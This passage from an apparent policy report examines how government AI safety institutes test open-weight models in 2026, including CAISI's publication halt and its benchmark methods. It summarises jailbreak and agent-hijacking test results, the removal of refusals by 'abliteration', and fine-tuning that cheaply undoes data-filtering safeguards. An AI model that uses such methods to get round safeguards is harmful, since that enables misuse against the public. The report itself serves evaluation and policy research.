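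The order also set up a rival convener by directing the Treasury to form, within 30 days, a clearinghouse where agencies, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. This work is close to that of the private Open Secure AI Alliance, and CAISI could have claimed it too. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

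Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that an intelligence agency would judge models by criteria that academics, journalists and smaller companies could not see. She accepted, however, that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Senator Mark Warner approved of giving the classified tests to the NSA, but worried that officials might use the scheme to press companies for political favours. The NSA may well be the right body to test for dangerous exploits, but a secret benchmark does little for a joint research programme because outside researchers can't repeat the tests or build on them.

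### What the publication halt covered

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI went on testing models internally and working with other agencies, so the halt applied only to what it could tell the public. Some officials resented Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given others work that CAISI already did. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, argued for strengthening CAISI.

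On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, asking them to let CAISI continue its work and publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His main examples were tests of open-weight models. CAISI had reported serious security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and Budd argued that such findings helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He also wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together instead of one replacing the other.

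At least one assessment appeared after the halt began. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released as an open-weight model on 16 June, a week after the Journal's article. Yet the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The published record fits two explanations. Officials may have relaxed the halt for a time and then restored it, or they may have made an exception for a Chinese model because criticism of Chinese models suits American policy. An exception would be worse for a convener, because outsiders would learn about the faults of Chinese open-weight models and nothing comparable about American ones.

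### The decision to leave open-weight models out

The administration finished its testing framework at the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and called companies to the White House on 4 August to discuss it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme they could not read. This is a particular problem for small open-weight developers, which are less likely to be invited.

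Reports from the same meeting said the framework would exempt open-weight models. Reuters, in *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests* (carried by The Business Times), cited two people familiar with the discussions. POLITICO's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the policy. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, emphasized that the exemption would spare Chinese models, while Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, described it as covering models made by American companies. Reuters and POLITICO reported no national limit, so the exemption probably covers both. All of these accounts rely on anonymous sources. Nobody outside could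 check the framework's wording because it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The reports gave no official reason for the exemption. At a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas, Cairncross said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet have the advanced capabilities of the best American systems. That may have been a fair reason in early August, but it became weaker in September, when Anthropic's internal test put GLM-5.3 close to its own Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws.

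The exemption changes less than it seems to, because the institute can still test a model after publication. But the framework gives open-weight developers no established way to get a test before publication, while they can still change the model or withhold it. CAISI's own mandate allows voluntary agreements with these developers, so it could offer early tests outside the framework if the White House let it.

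### Closer to the White House

A few days after the institute was renamed in late September, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work in the field, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. The article lists other leaders from the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of War and the federal personnel office, but nobody from NIST.

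On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a Reuters story based on reporting by The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, so the formal move would follow an existing arrangement.

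The Associated Press gave more detail on 8 November in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), published by ABC News. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was serving as acting director. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and money.

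A tester that the president's staff listen to is more useful than one they ignore, and CAISI had suffered from being ignored. But companies and academics who share embarrassing results with CAISSI now have to think about who else will see those results and what the White House might do with them. They also can't check CAISSI's conclusions while it publishes so little.

### Bills to put the institute into law

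An act of Congress could give the institute fixed duties that an official could not cancel at will. Transformer described two proposals in the summer of 2026. One, the AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write CAISI's existing work into law and modestly increase its budget. It also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and gain new powers. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, thought the bill would let CAISI do its present work slightly better. The bill would also protect that work from a hostile administration, which matters more after the events of 2026.

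The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would go further. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and put it in charge of licensing independent auditors. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice. An auditor could then examine an open-weight model before release, but only if its developer were subject to American law. The sponsors had not formally introduced the draft when Transformer wrote about it, partly because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state laws. They were trying to pass parts of it separately.

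Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead proposed an independent regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision, according to the Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Companies would have a large say in safety reviews. That might work for a few American developers with a shared interest in their reputation. It seems less likely to work for open-weight models, because most of their leading developers are in China.

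MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported that five Democratic senators asked for a public framework in law at the beginning of August, arguing that sudden and unexplained restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese open-weight ones. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to bring forward AI legislation as soon as possible, shortly before the House was due to leave until after the November elections. The institute therefore had no law to protect it going into the autumn's changes.

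### Britain: influence without powers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created it without an act of Parliament and could close it the same way. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for companies that develop the most powerful models, and ministers also spoke of giving the institute a basis in law. Two years later, as Transformer noted, UK AISI still had no direct regulatory powers. Its legal position is much the same as CAISSI's.

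UK AISI's influence is much greater, according to Transformer. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence body, and its advice informs regulators' work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the models' safety documents listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI.

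CAISI may have made findings that the documents omit, since companies choose what to include and some findings may be secret. Still, the comparison shows that an institute can affect a developer's work without legal power over the developer. UK AISI has much more money and staff, which explains part of the difference. Steady political support probably explains another part. UK AISI is close to the prime minister's office, much as CAISI is now close to the president's, but UK AISI has continued to publish.

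UK AISI's influence depends mostly on developers wanting a government test before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have reason to want one because they sell to governments and large companies and can fix what the testers find. An open-weight developer in another country may have no relationship with the British government, so UK AISI may be able to test its model only after publication, too late to fix the copies already in use.

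### Europe: a regulator with an open-source exemption

The EU AI Office has the powers that the institutes lack. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The rules began to apply to new models in August 2025, and the office gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer and access to a model so that it can test the model itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability on the European market, or withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

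The Act exempts developers of open-source models from some of its requirements. To qualify, a developer must let people use, change and share the model freely under its licence, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. The developer then doesn't have to prepare the technical documents that other developers must give to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. A restrictive licence can remove the exemption, and Moonshot's might, because it requires large companies that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement.

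The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes such a risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, whether or not they publish the weights. The United States reportedly exempts open-weight models from its voluntary tests regardless of their capability. Europe's threshold makes more sense if the concern is what a model can do. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained for hacking could fall below the threshold.

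Regulators can convene as well. While the office was preparing to enforce the Act, it brought together nearly a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society to help draft a code of practice. Independent experts led the drafting. Developers had a strong reason to take part because following the code is a recognised way to show that they meet their legal duties. The code appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused. The law still applies to Meta, whereas a voluntary institute could not compel a company that refused to cooperate.

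### Canada and India: institutes spread across research bodies

Some governments have given much of the work to researchers outside the civil service. Canada's institute belongs to the federal innovation department but supports academic projects through CIFAR, a research organisation that funds scientists. The National Research Council, a government laboratory, handles work on the government's own priorities. India's institute has a small central office in the government's AI programme, and universities carry out its projects on subjects such as bias, privacy and the detection of faked media.

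Neither can regulate developers. Canada's proposed AI law died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so the Canadian institute has no AI regulator to back it either. An institute spread across universities is well suited to research on open weights, because each university can download the same model and study it without negotiating for access. Independent academics are also harder for a government to silence than civil servants. But a loose group of universities is poorly suited to holding secret weapons data, and no university can speak for the government in a dispute with a large developer.

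### What no institute can do about open weights

An institute cannot compel a developer to show it an unreleased model. It needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model for as long as the developer controls access, but it can examine an open-weight model freely once the weights are published. To prevent harm, though, it has to win the developer's trust before publication, when the developer is most free to refuse.

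An institute also can't stop a developer from publishing a model. Other parts of a government sometimes have such powers, and the American government used them in 2026 when it forced Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI tested the models days before Anthropic took them offline, but Transformer concluded that the test results had little effect on the decision. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. The order worked because Anthropic runs its own models and could cut off access. The same order to an open-weight developer would have to arrive before the weights went online.

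Recall is even harder, because even the AI Office, which can order a model withdrawn, can't remove the copies on private machines. Hosting sites and companies that run large models for customers are easier to find than individual users, so a government with the right laws could order them to remove a model, but an institute can only ask. CISA's work with package repositories suggests that asking sometimes succeeds when the request comes with a practical standard.

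The last limit is that institutes have little or no authority over foreign developers. The American institute has none over DeepSeek, and UK AISI has none over Moonshot. Europe can fine a foreign developer that puts a model on the European market, but the fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European business. An American law that bound only American developers would leave out most of the companies that lead in open weights. Amodei's proposal for mandatory testing faces this problem, which is why he wanted the tests to be global.

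### Is a body without power a better convener?

The argument for keeping institutes without regulatory powers is that companies will be more candid with them. Showing a fault to a regulator may give it grounds for a fine or a delay, whereas showing it to an institute mainly risks embarrassment. People who distrust government power also find voluntary testing easier to accept. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, told CyberScoop that testing was important but that mandatory licences would have deeply concerning implications. He also warned against using the executive order to punish companies for political reasons.

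A company will be candid with an institute only if it trusts everyone who will see its test results. CAISI cannot delay a release, but it works with agencies and White House officials who can delay or influence one. The Wall Street Journal reported that, according to analysts, companies might change their release plans if they feared that security officials would call a model risky. An institute can therefore lose developers' trust even if it has no power over releases itself. An agreement on who may see test results, and for what purpose, would encourage more candour than a general promise not to regulate.

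Transformer argues that CAISI's expertise has little effect because nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen. The treatment of Anthropic's models supports this argument, but the British example weakens it, since companies and ministers listen to UK AISI without any such duty. Congress could require American officials to consider CAISI's findings before they restrict a model. This would make CAISI harder to ignore without giving it power over developers.

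What an institute can do about open-weight models depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate. Developers that want to make their models safer need a trusted tester and shared tools, and an institute can provide both without legal powers. A developer that wants to publish a dangerous model quickly will ignore an invitation to collaborate. Only a binding rule can stop it, and only in a country that can enforce the rule before publication. It may be better to split the work between an institute that developers can approach in confidence and a regulator that deals with those that refuse to cooperate.

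One way an institute can reach developers who refuse to meet it is to publish what it finds. If it downloads a model, shows that the safeguards fail and explains how it ran the test, hosts, business customers and other governments can act on the result. None of this requires the developer's agreement. Losing permission to publish therefore harms an institute that works on open-weight models more than lacking the power to regulate.

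## What does an institute add by testing open-weight models?

Developers usually publish test scores along with a model's weights, so an institute's test is only worth paying for if it shows something those scores don't. For example, DeepSeek's own scores put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, but CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. DeepSeek picked the benchmarks in its own report, while CAISI chose its benchmarks without regard to the results and included some that are not public.

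### How an institute tests a published model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in detail. The first step is to get the weights, which requires no permission once they are public. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face after Z.ai released it on 16 June 2026. CAISI did not use Z.ai's online service because results there may differ, especially in tests of safeguards. Running its own copy also keeps the test questions away from the developer.

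CAISI then hosted the model on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings. It used a compressed version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own customers. A badly configured model can look weaker than it is. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies for the subject. To guard against this, CAISI repeated two of the benchmarks that Z.ai had reported and checked that the scores matched.

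Anyone can repeat a public benchmark, but a developer may have trained its model on it. CAISI therefore mixes public tests with private ones such as PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. To test hacking ability, it used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

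Each model also has a fixed compute limit, measured in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes. CAISI adds up all the tokens the model writes, 23 per cent of the new tokens it reads, and 2 per cent of all the tokens it processes, including repeats. An agent that writes 200,000 tokens, reads 400,000 new ones and processes 10 million in all would use 200,000 + 92,000 + 200,000 = 492,000, just under the limit of 500,000 that CAISI sets for one group of programming tasks. UK AISI has found that agents can solve harder tasks when testers raise the limit, so tests with a low limit can underestimate what a patient attacker would achieve.

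An open-weight model's scores mean little without other models to compare them with, so CAISI runs the same tasks on closed models through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without the public versions' outer filters. An institute needs the developers' help to get such versions, so its tests of open-weight models depend partly on good relations with the developers of closed ones.

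To combine the scores, CAISI borrows item response theory from school examinations. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fit all the results. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. A single score doesn't show whether a model is better at some kinds of task than others, so CAISI fits a separate scale for cyber tasks.

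The last step is to publish. CAISI (2026) finished its work on GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July, a month after the model's weights came out.

### What hosting requires

Open weights are free to download, but running a leading model takes a lot of hardware. In early 2026 the institute's parent agency, NIST, looked for companies that could supply it. *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026), a NIST notice revised on 10 March, asks for a service that can put a new open-weight model online within a few business days of release. The host must check that each model runs correctly, handle sudden surges in use, and keep no record of the testers' prompts or the model's answers.

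NIST's original notice, published two weeks earlier, listed seven requirements. The revision added three that allow more thorough tests. The first is the ability to send a model raw text, without the formatting that normally separates the user's words from the model's. The second is direct access to the chips so that testers can run any program on them, which would let them fine-tune a model as an attacker might. The third is a set of security controls, including a rule that all equipment and data stay in the United States.

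The notice was market research and didn't commit NIST to buying anything, but it shows what a convener could offer its partners. A university can download the same weights as CAISI but may not be able to afford to run them, so shared hosting would be a practical reason to join a collaboration. The rule about American equipment could make it harder to share that hosting with foreign institutes.

### What the tests found

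In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the performance gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of them. In security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards, the same model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models.

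CAISI ran these tests on downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so they don't cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service. MeriTalk reports that CAISI called the results preliminary and acknowledged "methodological limitations" in its measurements.

In spring 2026, CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. In mathematics the model was almost level with the best American systems, scoring 97 per cent on one test where GPT-5.5 scored 100. On the private PortBench it scored 44 per cent against GPT-5.5's 78. Most good models now pass some of the public tests, which therefore can't show much of a gap, so much of the measured difference between the models came from CAISI's private tests. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on its main hacking test from a sample of the tasks, so that figure is weaker than the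 rest.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out. The model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in hacking. On ExploitBench it earned 21.4 per cent of the available points, compared with 57.2 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview. On PortBench it scored 41.7 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 per cent, although Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as somewhere between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

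In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI didn't check whether those answers were correct, so the biology test measures the model's willingness to answer, not how dangerous its answers are.

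Six days after CAISI published those results, it and UK AISI released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which gives Moonshot's Kimi K3 a score of 32 per cent on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, while the best models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws. The joint assessment scores GLM-5.2 at 24 per cent on the same benchmark, slightly above CAISI's earlier figure, so differences of two or three points between reports are probably not meaningful.

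The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. The simulated network has deliberate weaknesses and no one defending it, so the result shows that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly protected network once it had a way in, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model could do against a well-defended one.

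### How to calculate a lag in months

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, turns test scores into a measure that non-specialists can use. UK AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

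The calculation for GLM-5.2 on the short tasks goes like this:

1. Take the model's average success rate across the 70 tasks.
2. Find the closed models with a comparable rate, which were Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex.
3. Subtract their release date from that of GLM-5.2. From February to June 2026 is 4 months.

On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released just under 7 months earlier, in November 2025. Together, the two results give UK AISI's range of 4 to 7 months. The table gives the lags for the American results, calculated the same way.

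| Open-weight model | Tester | What the test measured | Comparable closed model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Ability across five fields | GPT-5 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
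| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

A model's lag therefore depends on what is measured, and anyone who quotes a figure should name the measure. The method also depends on when closed developers release their models. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the open-weight models' best performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

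Through most of 2025, UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. The gap has plausibly narrowed since then, but the earlier figures come from internal tests that outsiders can't check, the two ranges overlap, and the 2026 range is based on two models. A shorter lag also doesn't mean that open-weight models have caught up in ability. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever recorded, and the study doesn't predict when an open-weight model will match them.

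The difference in price may matter as much to an attacker as the lag. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, although each attempt gets less far.

### Testing before release

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, only the developer can give them to an institute. The British and American institutes have for years tested closed models with access granted by developers. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes one joint test from late 2024. OpenAI later let UK AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse on an ongoing basis, not tied to a single launch. A fix to an open-weight model can reach every copy only if it is made before the weights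 are published.

An early test of an open-weight model should also cover modified versions of the model, because an attacker will be able to change the weights. For this, the institute needs the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model on the developer's machines. An open-weight developer should find it easier to share the weights than a closed developer would, since it plans to release them within weeks. Its main worry is probably that a bad result will delay the release or embarrass the company.

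There appears to be no public case of a developer giving a national institute the weights of an open-weight model before release. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes reported their assessment on 23 July, but they don't mention any cooperation from Moonshot, and the way it hosted the model limited them to a small set of tests. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under its own licence. UK AISI had planned a fuller test once the weights were out, but its list of publications shows none by late October.

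The nearest example of early cooperation involved a private tester. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to make it as dangerous as possible in biology, chemistry and hacking. The company's safety advisers concluded that even this version stayed below the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model, used as released, came close to the fine-tuned version. It concluded that publishing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology.

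OpenAI explains that it asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it because the fine-tuning took so many resources. One reviewer was METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2025) read an early draft of the study and examined its methods, but didn't judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI published them, and CAISI used gpt-oss as a reference model in its DeepSeek tests that September. An institute with limited computing power could also review a developer's worst-case test, but only if the developer runs one and reports it honestly.

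### What the tests give a collaboration

Tests by a trusted outsider give people who disagree about policy the same facts to argue from. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, a range wide enough to support almost any policy. By August 2026 general news outlets were repeating UK AISI's narrower figure for hacking, as in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That figure makes it harder to claim that open-weight models are years behind or have already caught up, though it doesn't settle whether open release is a good idea.

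Academics can download the same model and check much of the work, because ExploitBench and CAISI's collection of 285 hacking puzzles are public. But nobody outside CAISI can repeat PortBench, so readers have to trust CAISI's results on it.

The Kimi K3 assessment used UK AISI's simulated network and CAISI's method for combining scores. Both institutes also build their tests on the same free software. Shared methods make results comparable across countries, but they can also lead both institutes to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them does not necessarily confirm their findings.

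UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as the time defenders have to use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, warned that open-weight models might soon match Mythos and GPT-5.5 at hacking. Those two models appeared in April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would mean open-weight models match them between August and November. Anthropic's internal test in September, which put GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview at exploiting software flaws, fits that window. It is one test by a competitor, but it suggests that a lag in months can be a useful rough forecast.

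A forecast made months ahead lets a hospital or water company plan its repairs. The Kimi K3 report came four days before the weights were due. That is enough time to alert security teams but far too little to fix old equipment.

### The dispute over neutrality

CAISI's published tests of open-weight models are mostly of Chinese ones, and the government has presented the results as a national victory. When the DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) highlighted the phrase "adversary AI" for Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate China's leading models, so the choice of subject came from the White House. CAISI released the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 results after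 the halt on its public assessments began.

Chinese models lead the field in open weights, which is a good technical reason to test them. The results don't always favor American companies. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than a comparable American one, but it later found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than the American model closest to it in ability and price. CAISI also reported that no publicly known attack had hijacked an agent built on GLM-5.2. UK AISI independently matched GLM-5.2 in hacking with the same American model that CAISI did. American politics can't easily explain that agreement, since British ministers don't talk about dominating China, though a Chinese developer might not be wholly reassured because Britain is a close American ally.

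Some of the comparisons are easier to criticise than the hacking scores. When CAISI tested safeguards, it kept the outer filters on for American closed models but added none to GLM-5.2. The result is a fair guide for a company that runs GLM-5.2 as downloaded, though a company can add its own filter. It is a weaker measure of how well each developer trained its model. The 2025 report found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, but NIST's summary lists no matching test for American political narratives.

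CAISI's technical findings therefore deserve more trust than the way officials choose and announce them. A published rule would help. For example, the institute could commit to testing every open-weight model above a certain score, wherever it comes from, and reporting the results in the same form. American releases such as Amazon's Ergo would then go through the same process as Kimi. Such a rule would be easy to adopt and would give a Chinese company or a sceptical academic less reason to dismiss an unwelcome result.

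### Safeguards and altered copies

A capability score measures what a model can do when it complies with a request, but not how often it refuses. This omission is serious for a closed model, whose safeguards may stop most misuse. It matters less for an open-weight model, because a user can remove refusals by "abliteration", which means editing the weights that produce them. The capability score is therefore close to a measure of what a determined attacker will get. UK AISI hardly needed such methods with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which sometimes refused a task, because testers got past the refusals by asking again.

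Safeguard tests are still worth running because most ordinary users will never edit the weights. Businesses also need to know whether a hidden instruction in an email can take over their agents. CAISI describes its safeguard results for open-weight models as a lower bound on misuse because it used only prompts and did not test altered versions of the models.

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals and also teach it new skills, in which case the original capability score is too low as well. An institute can't test every copy that people make, but it can estimate the worst case by fine-tuning the model for harm and testing the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The direct access to chips that NIST asked for in March would let CAISI do this, though neither CAISI's GLM-5.2 report nor UK AISI's July study includes such a test. The test goes out of date as fine-tuning methods improve, so an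 institute would need to repeat it for open-weight models still in wide use.

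## What joint research and shared tools have institutes helped produce?

Institutes have helped produce research on safeguards that stay in a model after its developer publishes the weights, and free software for testing models. In the main research project, from 2025, UK AISI worked with the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models. They found that a model trained without certain biological knowledge is much harder to make dangerous later. A 2026 study with authors from UK AISI estimated that reversing this protection could still cost less than $100 in computing time.

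### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, where someone with a copy may be able to recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from learning that knowledge.

The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. These models are small compared with Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many parameters. They had the same design and amount of training text, so the team could attribute differences between them to the filtering.

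The filter works in three steps:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and draws up a list of key terms.
2. A simple program searches every training document for those terms. About 92 per cent of the documents contain too few of them to need a closer look, and go straight into the training set.
3. A small classifier, which the team trained on 198,184 labelled examples, reads the rest and removes those it scores above a set threshold. It can keep a harmless article that happens to mention pathogens.

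The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had caught. This removed 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed 5 per cent there. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips, and the classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model.

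The team measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. The questions cover harmless facts that are close to dangerous ones, so researchers can use them without handling real weapons information. A model can beat chance on the original test without knowing the subject, because always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46 per cent right, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, which left 868. It also made a harder version with 1,076 questions that never shows the model the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and reasoning.

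The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on biology text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose defences were added after training. Harmless fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology, but it quickly disabled the best of the other defences. A small firm that adapts a filtered model to write doctors' notes is therefore unlikely to undo the protection by accident.

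### How much protection this gives

Ten thousand steps use 300 million tokens, about 0.05 per cent of the text the models first learned from, which O'Brien and colleagues accept is not a large amount. Anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run several thousand more for little extra money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one such run at about 50 dollars in a footnote to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Filtering costs the developer far more, about 11,500 dollars for a day and a half on 80 chips at 4 dollars an hour each, the price that study uses for an H100.

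The 50-dollar figure applies only if the attacker already has suitable text to train on and knows how to use it. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the harder part to get. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars to make, and the team suggests that collecting good material could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time. That would stop most individuals but not a government, and it would protect the public only until someone trained an altered model and posted it online.

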